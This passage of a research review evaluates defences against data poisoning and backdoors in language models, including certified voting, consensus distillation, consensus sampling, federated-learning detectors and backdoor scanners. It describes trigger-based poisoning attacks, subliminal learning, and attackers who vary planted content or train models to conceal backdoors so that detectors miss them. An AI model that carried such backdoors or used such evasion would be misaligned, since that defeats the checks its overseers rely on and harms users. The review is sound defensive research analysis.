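Ghitu and Wicker tested both guarantees on OLMo-1B and two larger models. They divided a collection of preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one, into 20 shards and trained one model on each. For validity, the harmful output was the less safe answer in each pair. The results for OLMo-1B were:

| Changes to the training data | First token cannot change | First token cannot become the harmful one | Average length guaranteed stable | Average length guaranteed valid |
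|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 100% | 6.1 tokens | 20.8 tokens |
| 5 | 70.2% | 99.1% | 1.4 tokens | 19.3 tokens |
| 9 | 45.5% | 54.8% | 0.5 tokens | 9.2 tokens |

With even one changed example, only about six tokens are guaranteed to stay stable, fewer than in a typical sentence. With five changed examples, adding a run-off election to the voting raised the stability of the first token from 70% to 96%.

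The figures also improve if the attacker has to succeed on many prompts with the same poison. For batches of 100 prompts, Ghitu and Wicker calculated that nine changes could make at most 1% of the answers begin with the harmful token. This limits the total damage, but a user who depends on one particular answer could still receive one of the affected ones.

They also tried a real attack, poisoning about 10% of the preference data so that the models would mention a chosen subject whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" Attack success here means how much more often the subject appeared in these models' answers than in a clean model's.

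| Subject | One OLMo-1B model | Vote of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9.1% | 0% |
| Trump | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.6% |
| Tesla | 34.2% | 2.8% |

The guarantee cannot explain these results. It covers at most nine changes, and if the poison was spread across the dataset, every shard would have contained plenty of it. The shard models may have learned the backdoor only weakly, because each trained for 250 steps while the single model trained for 5,000. A single model trained for 250 steps might also have resisted the attack, but the paper does not report this comparison. Voting probably helped too. If each model mentions Tesla only occasionally, and at a different point in its answer, the name will rarely win a majority for any one token.

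In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned an adapter for OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on each shard to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the vote choose a different tool. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. They do not report how well one model would do if trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much splitting the data reduced accuracy.

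Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 changes. Running all the models in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but would require far more hardware.

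Another way to save time is to let each model write several tokens alone and then vote on the whole phrase. With five-token phrases, checking validity takes about a fifth of the computation. But models often word the same idea differently, which splits the vote. In Ghitu and Wicker's tests, later phrases still had stronger guarantees than earlier ones, because the models tended to give stock refusals. A strong guarantee can therefore mean only that the models agree on an unhelpful answer.

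### One teacher per supplier

Guarantees that count examples are of little use if a supplier's entire dataset is poisoned. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, propose a method for this case, Multi-Source Consensus Distillation:

1. The defender fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each supplier's data. These copies are the teachers.
2. The teachers together write new answers to all the prompts in the data. For each token, a consensus rule combines their probabilities.
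3. The defender fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the new answers.
4. Users receive only the student.

The student does not train on the suppliers' original answers or inherit any teacher's parameters. The defender doesn't need to know which supplier to trust, whereas CleanGen requires a reference model without the suspect model's backdoor.

The method assumes that the defender knows which supplier each example came from, and that more suppliers teach the wanted behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour.

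The simplest consensus rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose one of two teachers has the "open sesame" backdoor, and only two tokens are possible:

| | Whisk | Penguins |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned teacher | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Clean teacher | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0.99 | 0.01 |
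| Average, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The minimum rule reduces the chance of "Penguins" to about 1%, while averaging would leave it at 45%. But the rule can fail if the poisoned teacher is extremely confident. If that teacher gave "Whisk" a probability of 0.001 and "Penguins" 0.999, both minimums would be 0.001, and each word would have a 50% chance after rescaling.

Narang and colleagues' *base-relative* rule handles this case better. It compares each teacher with the base model. If all the teachers moved a token's probability in the same direction, the rule applies the smallest of their changes. Otherwise it uses the base model's probability. Suppose the base model gives "Penguins" a probability of 0.01. The poisoned teacher has raised it and the clean teacher has lowered it, so the rule restores 0.01. Because the rule falls back on the base model, it would also restore any poison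 that was already there.

Narang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of unwanted behaviour. In the simplest test, two datasets both taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but one also taught it to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". A student trained with the minimum rule ended 301 of 320 answers with a joke and never used either opening.

The second test involved *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a preference from data that does not mention it. The researchers told a model to prefer pandas or eagles, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed any that named the animal, so a search for suspicious words would have found nothing. They then combined these sequences with the joke examples. A student trained with the base-relative rule ended 86% of its answers with a joke. It named the two animals as its favourites only 0.55 percentage points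 more often in total than the base model did.

The third test used four teachers, all trained to identify what a user wanted from a voice assistant. One to three of them were also trained on bad medical advice, and the others on good advice. The table shows how often the resulting systems gave bad medical advice, out of 80 answers. The *quorum* rule uses the third-highest of the four probabilities, so three teachers can outvote the fourth.

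| Method | One bad teacher | Two bad teachers | Three bad teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on pooled data | 21% | 24% | 43% |
| Average of the four adapters | 6% | 24% | 36% |
| Quorum rule | 1% | 16% | 45% |
| Minimum rule | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Base-relative rule | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Student trained with the base-relative rule | 5% | 4% | 3% |

The students also identified users' requests correctly 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the base model. With three bad teachers, the base-relative rule works because one good teacher is enough to block a change and the base model rarely gave bad advice.

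This test is less realistic than it may look because it did not involve four independent suppliers. The bad teachers all learned from one dataset with different random seeds, and the good teachers likewise shared a dataset. The 80 answers also came from only 16 questions. In a separate experiment with five bad teachers and one good one, the student was also worse than its teachers' consensus. It gave bad medical advice in 12 of 320 answers, compared with 5 for the consensus, and told jokes in 203, compared with 251.

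None of these tests used a backdoor with a rare trigger. The models were fairly large, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Clean copies of smaller models agree less, so a rule that depends on agreement might remove more of what they have learned.

### Declining to answer

Instead of settling a disagreement token by token, a system can give no answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a method that chooses a model at random, has it write a complete answer, and accepts that answer with probability

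(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

Each model's probability is for the complete answer, and s is the number of models the defender assumes are safe. If the system rejects an answer, it tries again, and it abstains after a fixed number of failed attempts.

Suppose there are four models and s is 1. If the models give an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, it has a 50% chance of acceptance, because the lowest probability (0.01) is half the average (0.02). If one model gives a poisoned answer a probability of 0.5 and the other three each give it 0.001, its chance of acceptance is only 0.8%.

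If three of the four models share the backdoor and give the poisoned answer a probability of 0.5, the chance of accepting that answer rises from 0.3% with s = 1 to 89% with s = 3. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) also reports that consensus sampling becomes much less secure when an attacker controls the unsafe models, and proposes identifying and excluding those models.

Narang and colleagues compared consensus sampling with their own method. With s = 1, consensus sampling answered about 90% of the voice-assistant requests, where answers are short and follow a fixed format, but at most 2 of the 80 medical questions. Two models can assign very different probabilities to the same long answer, even when both would rate it as good advice, because small differences multiply over many tokens. With s = 3 and one bad teacher, consensus sampling answered 78 of the medical questions and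 gave bad advice once. In the test with "Eagle:" and "Topaz:", it abstained every time because neither teacher would begin an answer the way the other did.

### What agreement costs

Voting and consensus suppress anything that only a few models have learned, whether or not it is harmful. Narang and colleagues demonstrated this by removing the jokes from one of four datasets. Under the minimum rule, none of 128 answers ended with a joke, because a single teacher trained without jokes was enough to block them. Under the quorum rule, 104 answers did. A rare dialect or an uncommon medical condition that appears in only one supplier's data could disappear in the same way, and a quorum of three would not preserve it.

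Different wording causes a similar loss. When one dataset introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept only 5 in 128 answers. Narang and colleagues then had the teachers propose short continuations and counted those with similar meanings as partial support for each other, which raised the number kept to 111. These labels were easy to match, but longer passages that express the same idea differently would be harder to match.

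The methods also differ in when they require extra computation. Voting among 20 language models requires all 20 to process every token for as long as the system is in use. Small models make this more practical, since 20 copies of OPT-125M would occupy about 5 gigabytes. Multi-Source Consensus Distillation needs all the teachers only while they write the new training answers, 4,096 of them in the medical test. After that, users run a single student.

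No amount of computation helps if most of the sources share a fault and the rule follows the majority. This happened with the quorum rule when three of the four teachers had learned bad medical advice. An attacker could also create such a majority by posing as several suppliers. Requiring unanimity would prevent a faulty majority from deciding the outcome as long as one supplier remained independent, but it would also let any one supplier block useful knowledge.

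Models can also agree on wrong answers without an attacker. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examines groups of language models that discuss medical questions over several rounds. The amount of agreement at the end barely predicted whether the answer was right. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.512, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A score based on how the models reached agreement, including how long they disagreed and whether the vote changed, did better, with an AUC of 0.696. When the researchers presented evidence against the agreed answer, the models abandoned it in 14% to 26.5% of cases if it was wrong and in 3.3% to 5.5% if it was right.

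## Testing the detector before relying on it

The formulas for Multi-Model Rotation leave out much of what happens in real training, so a defender also needs evidence from tests. In a simulation by Behfar and Mortier, the system detected backdoors better than two rival methods. The simulation does not show how often the system would raise false alarms on realistic data.

### The simulation

Behfar and Mortier ran 100 simulated clients for 20 rounds. Each client had a 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 probability of being available in each round, depending on the test. The clients fine-tuned a small language model on their own texts, and the server averaged their updates and ran a detector. The main comparison used three replicas.

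The texts were artificial. Honest clients received a random selection from a pool of harmless sentence openings. The paper lists ten of these openings, including "Once upon a time," and "To bake a cake, first,". Malicious clients received the same openings plus three triggers: "open sesame", a sentence about a red button and another about a secret code.

Multi-Model Rotation had two rivals, both of which follow a single shared model:

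- The *trimmed-mean* detector discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. It raises its score when the longest client update is much longer than the median one.
- The *Flanders-style* detector is an adaptation of FLANDERS. It reduces each update to 128 numbers and measures how far the most distant recent update lies from a central one. If a client misses a round, the detector reuses that client's latest update.

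A system with no detector served as a further baseline.

### Detection scores

The main measure was AUC, here the chance that a poisoned case scores above a clean one. The approximate results for backdoors were:

| Participation probability | Multi-Model Rotation | Flanders-style | Trimmed-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75–0.9 | falls to 0.55 | rises to 0.65–0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.7–0.75 | 0.55–0.6 | 0.5–0.6 |
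| 1.0 | up to 0.9 | lower | lower |

Multi-Model Rotation did best at every participation level, and its advantage at low participation fits the theory that detectors based on client histories need frequent observations. But its score was lowest at the middle level, which the theory does not predict and which may be due to variation between runs.

Results for other attacks were worse. On scaled gradients, the AUC peaked at about 0.8 in the early rounds and then fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, close to chance. A simple check of update length might have caught these enlarged updates, but Behfar and Mortier compare the rival detectors only on backdoors.

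On slow drift, the AUC was about 0.3 to 0.45. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually scored poisoned cases as less suspicious than clean ones. If this pattern were reliable, a defender could reverse the scores and get an AUC of 0.55 to 0.7. The pattern could arise if malicious updates varied less than honest ones, which would bring the replicas closer together. It could also be due to chance in a small number of runs.

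It is also unclear which cases the AUC compares. With five malicious clients and a participation probability of 0.2, about a third of rounds have no malicious client. Suppose a test counts every round of an attacked run as poisoned, but rounds without malicious clients look clean. A detector that scored all the other poisoned rounds perfectly would then have an AUC of

0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84

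Poison from earlier rounds stays in the replicas, so the real limit could be higher. Still, readers need to know how the researchers labelled these rounds to interpret an AUC of 0.9.

Behfar and Mortier also report that Multi-Model Rotation detected attacks almost immediately, while the Flanders-style detector typically took one to three rounds at low participation. Detection speed means little without a false alarm rate, because a detector that raised an alarm every round would have no delay. Behfar and Mortier give detection delays even for the system with no detector, without explaining how it could detect anything.

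### More models did not give steadily stronger signals

An appendix describes tests with one, two, three and five models. Five of the 100 clients were malicious, the participation probability was 0.2, and each combination of attack and number of models had three runs with different seeds. The table shows the reported distances between models and what the server did:

| Models | Slow drift | Scaled gradients | Backdoor |
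|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No comparison possible | No comparison possible | No comparison possible |
| 2 | 0.60 in round 1; brief signal in the probe losses | 5.9–20.7 in round 2; intermittent alerts | 3.35–4.84; repeated spikes but no confirmed isolation |
| 3 | 82.52 and 99.47; two models quarantined, strong signal in one seed | 0.038; below the threshold | 0.35–0.59; minor spikes but no isolation |
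| 5 | 2.94–4.26; signals in two seeds | 3.82 in one seed; no anomalies in the others | 16.53–16.85 in one seed; no unusual distances in the others |

For scaled gradients, the distance was at least 150 times smaller with three models than with two, then rose again with five. Backdoors followed a similar pattern, but slow drift produced by far its largest distances with three models.

The number of models should not have such a large effect. If about 20 available clients are divided equally, two models get ten each and five models get four each. By the first theorem, the expected squared distance after one round would then be 2.5 times larger with five models. Differences between seeds or in how the code calculated the distances more likely explain the much larger swings in the table.

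Behfar and Mortier suggest that adding models can amplify the signal from persistent attacks such as slow drift. Their evidence is mainly the three-model case, where the strong signal appeared in one seed. Three runs are too few to estimate a detection rate. If a detector succeeds in one of three runs, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 1% to 91%.

The table also has no row for clean training, so readers cannot tell whether a distance of 3.82 would be unusual between clean replicas.

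### Artificial text, adapted rivals and overhead

Behfar and Mortier say they used artificial text because they wanted to test detectors, not to train a useful language model. They argue that the detectors respond to the geometry of the updates rather than the meaning of the text. Short prompts also let them control how many clients are malicious and how often each takes part.

This is a reasonable way to check that the system runs and can respond to an attack, but the choice of text affects how much the clients' updates differ. All honest clients drew from the same small pool, so their updates probably differed much less than those of people who write about different subjects or in different dialects, which would make the poisoned updates easier to detect. Multi-Model Rotation also uses losses on probe texts, which depend directly on what the models have learned about language.

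The comparison with FLANDERS has a different weakness. Gabrielli and colleagues tested the original method on image classifiers, against attacks that severely damage a model. In one test on handwritten digits, it raised accuracy under attack from 18% to 78%. The adapted version had to detect subtle backdoors in a language model, using only 128 numbers per update. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence of how well the original would do with its full inputs and a suitable attack.

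Neither rival method used the probe texts, so some of Multi-Model Rotation's advantage may come from those texts rather than from having several models. Testing a single model with the same probe texts would have helped separate the two effects.

Behfar and Mortier also report, surprisingly, that Multi-Model Rotation had the lowest running time and active memory use of all four systems, including the one with no detector. Three copies of DistilGPT-2 would need about 980 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, compared with about 330 for one. Adding copies and comparisons cannot by itself reduce the work, so the runs probably differed in some other way, such as the number of clients that trained in each round. In their conclusion, Behfar and Mortier write that the extra replicas do add modest overhead.

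According to the conclusion, the tests also do not fully cover attackers who adapt to the detector, and larger numbers of replicas and very irregular participation need more study. The code is available, so other researchers could run the missing tests.

Such gaps are common in this field. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 papers on defending federated learning. About 30% relied solely on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is naturally hard to poison. Around half spread the data evenly over the clients, and about 40% used only simple attacks. *SoK* (2025) introduces a benchmark of more than 32 attacks and defences, and also criticises earlier studies for inconsistent settings and limited comparisons.

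By these standards, the simulation has some strengths. It includes clients that take part irregularly, and the appendix tests use a realistically small share of malicious clients. Many studies instead guarantee the attacker a place in every round. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how many clients an attacker might need to control for this to hold. If a server randomly selects 10 of 100 clients per round, the attacker would need at least 71 of them for a 99% chance that four or more are selected. When the paper tested attacks under more realistic conditions, several became unstable or stopped working.

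### Real text and matched clean runs

A sound test would use text written by real people and divided by author. One candidate is the Stack Overflow dataset that Khan and colleagues used, which contains about 136 million training examples from 342,477 users of the programming website. Before testing the detector, the tester would check that the attack works without a defence. In Khan and colleagues' large-scale test on this dataset, the attack had no effect even on plain averaging, so a detector would have had no damage to prevent.

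Every poisoned run also needs a clean counterpart whose data are spread just as unevenly across clients. If five malicious clients have texts containing "open sesame", five honest clients in the clean run could have ordinary stories containing the same phrase. If the detector raises an alarm in both runs, it is responding to unusual text rather than to poison.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, provide a good example of this kind of control. They studied poison that has no trigger word but makes a model insert a chosen name or sentence whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing verse. Their method compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

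1. It gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and finds the three tasks on which their next-word probabilities differ most.
2. It has both models answer prompts from those tasks.
3. It raises an alarm if a new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task but in none of the base model's answers.

Some of the clean models that Sun and colleagues tested had learned the same task as a poisoned model, but from the original answers. One measure of the models' internal activity ranked the poisoned task among the top three for all 108 poisoned Llama models. But when the researchers compared three poisoned models with these clean controls, the measure ranked the task first in the controls too. It was detecting that a model had learned the task, whether or not the data were poisoned.

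Tests on clean models also show why a high detection rate is not enough. When the researchers supplied the correct task but removed the comparison with the base model's answers, the method caught 107 of the 108 Llama models but raised false alarms in 96 of 430 tests on clean models. With the comparison, it caught 64 poisoned models and raised no false alarms in those tests.

### Fair rivals and a fixed false alarm rate

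All detectors in a test should have the same resources. If 21 clients are available, training three replicas with seven clients each takes about as much client computation as training one model with all 21. A single-model detector should therefore get all 21 updates, the same probe texts, and the same number of clean runs for setting its threshold. The tester should also compare the final models' quality, because each replica learns from only a third as many clients per round.

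The main result should be the detection rate at a false alarm rate that the defender can accept. AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, including ones that would cause far too many false alarms. Suppose clean and poisoned scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUC then corresponds to these detection rates:

| AUC | Attacks caught at a 5% false alarm rate | Attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate |
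|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 57% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 2% |

Under this assumption, even a detector with the best AUC reported for Multi-Model Rotation would miss more than two thirds of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. Real scores may be distributed differently, so a tester has to measure the detection rate directly. Sun and colleagues report that their method, when given the correct task, had an AUC of 0.982 on the Llama models but caught only 59% of them at its chosen threshold.

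They also separate attacks that worked from those that did not. Of the 108 attacks on Llama models, 53 made the chosen content appear in at least 60% of answers, and the full method correctly identified the poisoned task in 45 of these. Missing an attack that has little effect matters less than missing one that succeeds. Behfar and Mortier do not report how often their triggers worked, so readers cannot separate their results this way.

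### Harm before the alarm

The average time to detection should include attacks that the detector misses. Suppose it catches three of ten attacks after one round each and misses the other seven over 20 rounds. The average is one round if the tester counts only the caught attacks, but 14.3 rounds if each missed attack counts as a delay of 20 rounds.

Even a short delay in detection can be too long if the model learns the backdoor quickly or the server has already saved a poisoned checkpoint. Suppose the server saves a checkpoint every five rounds, poison arrives in round 3, and the alarm sounds in round 7. Returning to the checkpoint from round 5 would restore a poisoned model. A test should therefore measure the attack success rate when the alarm sounds and again after the rollback.

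Results from the final round alone can be misleading, since a backdoor may work in one round and fade in the next. In their study of federated learning under practical conditions, Chen and colleagues recommend measuring together how well an attack works, how stable it is over time and how much it damages ordinary performance. This damage also matters to the attacker, because a sudden loss of quality may reveal the attack without a special detector.

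Average accuracy can hide harm to particular clients, but only 4% of the papers Khan and colleagues reviewed measured results for each client separately. This omission is serious for a detector that excludes clients, because excluding every speaker of a rare dialect might barely change average accuracy while making the model much worse for those speakers.

### Attackers who know the detector

A published detector will face attackers who have read about it. Tests should therefore include malicious clients that coordinate their updates, poison that builds up gradually, and poison spread evenly across the clients, because comparing replicas works poorly against all three. The low scores on slow drift suggest that Multi-Model Rotation is vulnerable to gradual attacks even when they aren't tuned to its thresholds.

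The tester should also measure how much attacks weaken when they are changed to evade the detector. Sun and colleagues tried 12 attacks that varied the wording of the planted content to avoid their search for repeated phrases. All 12 were less effective than the originals, and only two still succeeded at least 60% of the time. The method caught both, but it missed another attack of this kind that succeeded more than 60% of the time. A detector that attackers can evade can still be useful if evading it usually weakens their attacks.

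### What a few clean runs can establish

A detector that raises no false alarms in a small test may still raise many in use. If its true false alarm rate is f, the probability of no false alarms in n independent clean runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs without a false alarm | Highest plausible false alarm rate |
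|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After 20 clean runs without a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 14%. The 20 rounds of a single run do not count as 20 independent tests. The tester also cannot reuse the runs that set the threshold for this test, since the threshold was chosen to fit them.

For a small model, 59 clean runs may be feasible. With three replicas per run, that means fine-tuning 177 models. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 1% would take almost 900 models, assuming no run produced a false alarm.

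### Scanning a single model

A defender can also look for signs of a backdoor inside one finished model. This doesn't require separate groups of clients, and it can work even if every available model was poisoned in the same way, so it is an important alternative to any method based on disagreement.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for this purpose. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples:

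1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and has it continue the text under 510 different settings. The outputs often contain fragments of training examples.
2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs as possible triggers.
3. It adds each candidate to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs: the rest of the prompt is only weakly connected to the candidate in the model's internal processing, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the model's normal answer.
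4. It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and five of six models whose trigger made them write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but by the formula above, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 21%.

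The scanner did worse on the smallest models, catching 9 of 12 fixed-output backdoors in models with 270 million or 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 27 of 29 in larger ones. But backdoors in small models can also be easier to catch, because the scanner may not need to find the whole trigger phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

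Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. Sun and colleagues found that the published scanner flagged two of four models with explicit triggers and none of 18 with task-based poison, which has no trigger phrase to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a related test on a backdoor triggered by an obsession with a fictional world. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor. That test used a single setting and very short outputs, so it was not a full rerun of the scanner, but it suggests that triggers based on meaning may be harder to draw out of a model than fixed phrases.

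When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two earlier detectors on their own models, the detectors performed worse than the original papers reported. Results reported by a detector's developers may therefore not hold for other models and attacks, which is another reason to be cautious about the single simulation of Multi-Model Rotation.

Microsoft describes the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It notes that the scanner needs access to the model's parameters and works best when a trigger produces a fixed response. An attacker who knew the method could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches less useful.

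*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of test models, with roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each configuration has a clean control trained without the poisoned examples. The backdoors make models answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about a particular person. The defender knows which behaviour to look for and has the model's parameters, but has neither the training data nor a clean version for comparison.

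In the most successful search, Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger in the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real defender would know neither the trigger nor its position. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a given single-token trigger only about 19% of the time. A defender could test the whole vocabulary, but testing every two-token phrase would mean trying about 16 billion.

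Some models also misbehaved in response to almost anything. In one 4-billion-parameter model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the model's label from "unsafe" to "safe", so although the real trigger ranked first, its rank meant little. In another test, the real trigger ranked 345th. More sophisticated searches, which used the model's gradients to construct inputs, never recovered a trigger and instead found general ways to make the models misbehave. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

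They also tried training models to hide a backdoor by staying close to the original model on ordinary inputs. The general abilities of the largest models collapsed. In the other models, the backdoors for negative writing still worked about 68% of the time, but those for answering harmful requests worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without concealment. As in the tests of *Localize-and-Detect*, hiding an attack often weakened it, but not always.

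The published results for these methods are:

| Method | What the defender needs | Poison detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Model Rotation | Control of training and several groups of clients | AUC of 0.75–0.9 on backdoors at low participation | Not reported |
| *Localize-and-Detect* | Outputs of the model and its base model | Correct task found in 117 of 216 models | 1 of 30 |
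| Microsoft's scanner | Parameters of one model | 36 of 41 models with fixed outputs | 0 of 13 |
| *ToxScreen* token search | A known unwanted behaviour and a list that includes the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests | No overall rate reported |

These figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because the attacks, models and definitions of success all differ. Comparing the methods fairly would require running them on the same poisoned and clean models. For Multi-Model Rotation, that would mean saving every replica during training, so that a scanner could examine the replicas whose distances the server measured.

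A defender who scans a single model still needs a trusted reference. In *ToxScreen*, some backdoored models' scores on a truthfulness test differed by up to 10 percentage points from those of matched clean models, but a defender without a clean model would not know what score to expect. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos says that no scan can prove a model safe, and that a defender can reliably detect direct tampering with a model's parameters only by comparing them with the originals.
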